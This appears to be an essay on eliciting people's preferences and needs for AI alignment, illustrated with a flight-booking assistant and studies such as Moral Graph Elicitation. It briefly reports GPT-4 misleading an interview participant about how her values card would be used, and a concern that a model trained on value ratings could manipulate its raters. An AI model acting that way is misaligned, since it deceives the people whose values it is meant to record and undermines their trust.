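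Both sides have a point about designing questions. Nussbaum's list includes the ability to move freely from place to place under bodily integrity, so a developer who checked the options "lower fare", "shorter journey" and "roomier seat" against it would probably notice that none of them covers mobility. But the list doesn't mention stairs, so somebody who knows airports still has to work out that a traveller may need a step-free connection.

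### Five premises

An optimist might claim that enough good choice questions could convey any need. That claim rests on five premises:

1. The need can appear as an option.
2. The person recognises it.
3. Her choice reflects it.
4. Trade-offs between needs fit on one scale.
5. Her answer stays true long enough to act on.

If each premise held for 90% of a person's needs, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%.

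**The need can appear as an option.** In one sense this is always possible, because the options can be letters. After a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, he dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reached the right letter. Five yes-or-no questions can pick out any of 32 symbols, so a traveller could spell the 19 characters of "I cannot use stairs" by answering 95 questions. She would have to answer only one if the system asked whether she needs a step-free route.

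Multiple-choice answers can in principle carry enough information, but someone has to think of the right questions. Twenty yes-or-no features describe about a million possible outcomes, which make about 550 billion pairs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can select the few pairs worth asking about without a theory of what people value. For example, a system might find out whether someone values integrity by asking her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but only a designer who already understands integrity would know to ask that.

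A defender of preferences can reply that designers can take ideas from anywhere, including Nussbaum's list, and still record the answers as preferences. Edelman and colleagues call this a hybrid that brings in ideas about value from outside. Borrowing these ideas undermines any claim that preference questions are neutral, but it gives developers no reason to stop asking them.

Multiple-choice questions can miss a need that the person doesn't recognise. Suppose a traveller has an inherited tendency to form blood clots and doesn't know it. She picks a window seat on a 14-hour flight because she wants to sleep undisturbed. Her answer accurately reports what she wants, and the system interprets it correctly, but she needs a seat that is easy to get up from. Human and Watkins criticise AI research for assuming that people can readily distinguish their needs from their wants and easily express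 those needs. The philosopher Stephen McLeod, whom they cite, has questioned whether people can know their needs at all.

The usual preference-based reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what the traveller would choose if she knew the relevant facts. This works well here, since she would almost certainly take the aisle seat if she knew about the risk of clots. Edelman and colleagues object that the theory of preferences doesn't define full information. A medical risk should obviously count, but it is less clear whether an informed traveller must also have seen photographs of plane crashes.

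A choice question can still help if it asks about facts instead of preferences. Suppose 2% of travellers have a raised risk of blood clots, and 60% of those at-risk travellers have a close relative who has had a clot, compared with 5% of other travellers. If a traveller answers yes to a question about her relatives, the probability that she is at risk rises from 2% to about 20%. She has given evidence of a need she didn't know she had. But this works only because doctors already know how the answer relates to the need.

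**A choice may not reflect a need.** Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair has never been able to reach the toilet on a plane. She has learned to stop drinking hours before a flight and no longer thinks of this as a hardship. When the assistant asks what matters to her, she ranks an accessible toilet last. This is an adaptive preference, meaning that she has lowered her expectations to match what is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Sen and Nussbaum with drawing attention to the problem. More questions of the same kind won't help, because her consistent answers will make the system more confident that the toilet matters little to her.

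Some theorists reply that the system should use "laundered" preferences, corrected for distortions such as hardship or addiction. It could ask what she would want if every plane had a toilet she could reach. But it is hard to decide what counts as a distortion. A passenger who is fasting for religious reasons also drinks nothing, and nobody should correct that choice. Sen's distinction separates the two, since only the fasting passenger could drink and use the toilet, but their rankings don't show what they are able to do. Outsiders can also mistake contentment for resignation, so it is safer for the assistant to offer her a flight with an accessible toilet than to decide for her that she wants one.

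Choices also reflect attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant doesn't take reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries the fashionable one, while Kate books the mediocre one. Suppose both of them value the fashionable restaurant at 10 and the mediocre one at 4. A system that assumes people maximise expected utility will wrongly infer that Kate values the fashionable restaurant at less than 8. The preference-based approach can solve this problem well by adding a number for caution to the response model and asking some questions that involve risk.

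Some trade-offs may not fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal. If they were equal to her, an extra $100 for moving should make her prefer to move. If she is still torn, she has what they call a preferential gap.

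No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to assign staying the same utility as both moving and moving with $100, although she prefers moving with $100 to moving without it. If the system forces her to pick, she may choose each country about half the time, with or without the money, and the system may infer that $100 is worth nothing to her.

Incomparable goods and needs that can't make up for each other are different problems. Suppose a system scores two living arrangements from 0 to 1 on food and company. One scores 0.9 on food and 0.1 on company, and the other scores 0.5 on both. A sum with equal weights rates them equally, although the first leaves the person almost without company. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 and 0.25, which fixes this problem and keeps a single scale. For a preferential gap, where a person neither prefers one option nor likes both equally,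 a system needs something more flexible, such as a range of utilities for each option or a separate score for each value. It also needs to offer an answer such as "I can't compare these", distinct from "I like them equally".

How much this matters depends on the decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning among the narrow tasks where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort, so a single scale is adequate. A single scale is therefore enough for most of what a flight-booking assistant does, but not for helping people decide where to live.

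People's priorities change, so an answer may not stay valid. A traveller who used to choose adventurous routes might choose predictable ones after having a child. A system can allow for such changes by giving answers less weight as they age. If the traveller's priorities have a 2% chance of changing each month, an answer has about a 62% chance of still being valid after two years, and the system can ask again when that probability gets too low.

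This keeps the estimate current, but it doesn't settle what to do when a choice made now binds her later. The informed-preference reply doesn't help much, because she came to care about other things rather than discovering a mistake in her earlier answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving weight to a person's past, present and future preferences, but there is no obvious way to set the weights. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, so a snapshot can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. The assistant may also have caused the change. According to Edelman and colleagues, it becomes hard to distinguish preferences people would have reported themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. Needs are often steadier than preferences. The traveller may want a different airline next year, but if she can't use stairs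 now, she probably won't be able to then.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use problems like these to challenge four assumptions in AI alignment research: people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

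They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's preferences or assume that her preferences in one context apply in another. If a choice is hard, the assistant helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, lets those values change without steering them, and takes other people into account.

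They suggest modelling her choices in three stages. She evaluates each option separately by each of her values, then weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. A system that keeps the separate evaluations can represent a flight as fast, expensive and hard to board, whereas a single utility score would not show whether the high fare or the boarding stairs had lowered it.

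Under this proposal, choice questions are still useful because a good assistant has to learn each user's preferences. But the answers have less authority, because the assistant treats them as evidence about how to help the user and may have good reasons not to act on them directly.

One objection is that the standards may themselves depend on preferences, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. They answer that a rater who judges whether a response is helpful is applying a standard, not reporting what she would like for herself. The same click can be read either way, so the wording of the question matters. "Which flight would you take?" and "Which flight should an assistant recommend to this passenger?" may get different answers from the same person. The paper's arguments are deliberately brief, and it doesn't test an assistant built this way.

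Watkins and Human start from needs instead. They call for "needs-aware" AI that works with explicit definitions and measures of needs, rather than mostly pursuing what people want or will pay for, as current systems do. For the traveller, such an assistant might record that she cannot use stairs and list several ways to accommodate this, such as a lift, a step-free gate or assisted boarding. If no step-free connection existed, it could then look for a flight with assistance, whereas an assistant that had recorded only her preference for step-free connections might give up.

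The main difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what a need is. Human and Watkins count at least five interpretations in health care alone, and they think a single universal definition may not be desirable. They also recognise that whoever defines needs gains power over other people. An AI system that determines and prioritises a patient's needs has far more power than one that offers her several treatments. This is an advantage of choice questions, although whoever writes the options keeps some of the power. Neither paper presents a working system, so needs-aware AI is still a research programme.

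### Asking for reasons as well as choices

Some protocols try to collect the reasons that a single pick leaves out. Klingefjord and colleagues developed Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about how an AI system should answer a difficult question. They tested it on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions. In one, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refused to do his homework. In another, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice.

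GPT-4 asked participants what they pay attention to when they make choices of that kind. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked for a story from the person's life. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. The participant could edit the card until it seemed right.

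People then compared values by judging short stories rather than voting for their favourites. GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, such as from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation.

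When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. They used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winners. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements count in favour of D. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a values card.

The most promising result for unusual needs concerns people with relevant experience. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one, and the most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The method may therefore help a majority recognise something that a minority knows from experience, although this is only one example.

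Most participants (89.1%) also felt well represented by the process. After seeing one neighbouring value that others considered wiser than theirs and one that others considered less wise, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

These figures don't show that the process captured people's needs. The survey asked whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. A traveller who doesn't know about her blood clots could honestly say yes, and so could one who no longer expects a toilet she can reach. The researchers also hadn't yet tested a model trained on the graph, so nobody knew whether its advice would help people.

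In one published interview, the card left out a condition the participant insisted on. She opposed abortion on religious grounds, and GPT-4 wrote a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't support encouraging people to follow other religions. GPT-4 told her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, which was misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. She finally accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the paper doesn't include that condition, though a developer might have good reasons to reject it.

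Other results are ambiguous. Participants were about equally likely to consider a value wise for their question whether it came from that question (38.2%) or a different one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply in new situations, but the cards may also be so general that they seem to fit almost anywhere. GPT-4 designed the stories to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, which may have swayed people's answers. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* was also concerned that a model trained hard to earn high ratings on these values would have an incentive to manipulate the people rating it.

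In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) ran a more demanding test, in which a system had to predict people's judgements. In their main study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The participants watched a simulated agent gather apples and rubbish in a small orchard divided among four owners.

The system first sorts many examples of behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical one from each. She says whether the behaviour is respectful and explains why. A language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others she might consider. If this changes her mind, she can revise her answers. Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about, using

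uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

The uncertainty is 0.9 if the two probabilities are 55% and 45%, but only 0.1 if they are 95% and 5%. The user judges and explains the most uncertain example, and the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

The researchers compared this with a version that collected judgements and explanations but left out the guesses and suggestions. A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The researchers also made comparisons with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person. The orchard figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50%.

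| Method | Examples per person (orchard, car) | Orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 4, 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 4, 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue helped in both studies, although the result for the car is uncertain because the group was small. In the orchard, people used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. This explains why a single network for everyone did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, where the networks did better than the dialogue but needed five times as many examples.

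Some participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the system may have scored higher partly because it had influenced their definitions. The version without dialogue had no record of the suggestions. The researchers could check this by having people label cases before the dialogue and again a few weeks later. Even at its best, the system misjudged about a third of the cases, though it had to learn only one value in a very simple world.

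### People who don't answer

Some people can't answer a system's questions. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and non-human animals, and suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for them. But representatives also have their own interests. If a parent picks a cheap overnight flight for herself and a baby, the system learns how she weighs her fare against the baby's sleep, not what the baby needs. Asking separately "What does the baby need on this trip?" would at least distinguish the baby's needs from the parent's trade-off.

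Nobody asks the other people a trip affects, although they could answer too. A night flight affects people who live near the airport, and a late arrival affects the relative who has to drive there at 2 am. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers who can't ask everyone affected choose a representative sample or let people elect or appoint representatives. That makes sense for rules that apply to millions of bookings, but for a single trip, the assistant can only ask the traveller whom else it should consider.

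### When people disagree

Even if everyone answers, their answers may conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, which we can apply to colleagues who have to take the same flight:

| Number of colleagues | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cheap | Fast | Roomy |
| 4 | Cheap | Roomy | Fast |
| 9 | Fast | Roomy | Cheap |
| 4 | Roomy | Cheap | Fast |
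| 2 | Roomy | Fast | Cheap |

The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. The roomy flight wins with 25 points, ahead of the fast flight with 24 and the cheap one with 20. Instant runoff removes the roomy flight, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices. The cheap flight then beats the fast one 12 to 11.

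Ranked pairs compares two flights at a time. Majorities prefer cheap to fast (12 to 11), fast to roomy (13 to 10) and roomy to cheap (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The method drops the narrowest result, cheap over fast, so the fast flight wins. Three reasonable rules have picked three different flights from the same answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the standard way of training a language model on many raters' comparisons is equivalent to using the Borda count.

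No rule based on rankings avoids every such problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet both conditions.

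One solution is to use more information than rankings contain, such as how much each person stands to gain or lose. But adding up utilities can sacrifice one person's needs to other people's convenience. Suppose a cheaper flight gives each of 22 colleagues 0.1 units of utility, but the 23rd uses a wheelchair and cannot board it, so she loses 1 unit. The total gain is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, so a system that maximizes total utility books the flight and leaves her behind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives, including giving more weight to the people most affected, or giving a veto to anyone with a claim that others ought to respect.

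The system can apply such a rule only if it can distinguish needs from preferences. A colleague who can't board the cheap flight and one who dislikes the airline's coffee could both rank that flight last. Groups therefore have a particular reason to ask "Is there any flight you couldn't take?" before asking anyone to rank the flights.

### How to measure coverage

The trials described so far measured how well a system predicted choices, how good its recommendations were or how people felt about it. None measured what share of people's needs a protocol captures. Human and Watkins noted in 2022 that measures of needs and how well they are met were limited, partly because definitions conflict.

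Researchers could study coverage for something as narrow as a trip. They could recruit 300 people who are about to fly, including many with disabilities, chronic illnesses or small children. One group would answer only choice questions. Another would first answer an open question about anything they need on the trip, then the same choice questions. A third would write instructions. Two assessors would then separately list each traveller's needs. One could talk through the journey with her from door to door, while the other used her medical history and a checklist based on a list like Nussbaum's. Coverage would be the share of these needs that appears in the assistant's profile of her.

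The assessors would miss some needs too, but the overlap between their lists would help researchers estimate how many. Suppose one assessor finds 400 needs across all the travellers, the other finds 300, and 200 are on both lists. The second assessor has found half of the needs on the first one's list. If the assessors find needs independently, the second has also found about half of all needs, so there are about 600 in total. Together they have found 500, which leaves about 100 that both missed. The number missed is probably higher, because a need that is hard for one assessor to notice is likely to be hard for the other.

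The researchers should report coverage for each group of travellers as well as the average, which could hide poor results for a small group. They should also ask travellers whether the assistant understood what they needed, and compare the answers with the measured coverage. This would test whether people who feel well represented are more likely to have their needs recognised. After the trip, they could record which needs went unmet, and whether the protocol missed them, the assistant ignored them or no available flight could have met them.

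The result would still depend on what the assessors count as a need. A need that only an assessor recognises may be a serious health risk the traveller hasn't noticed, or just the assessor's own idea of a good trip. Travellers should therefore be able to dispute entries, and the study should report coverage with and without the disputed ones.
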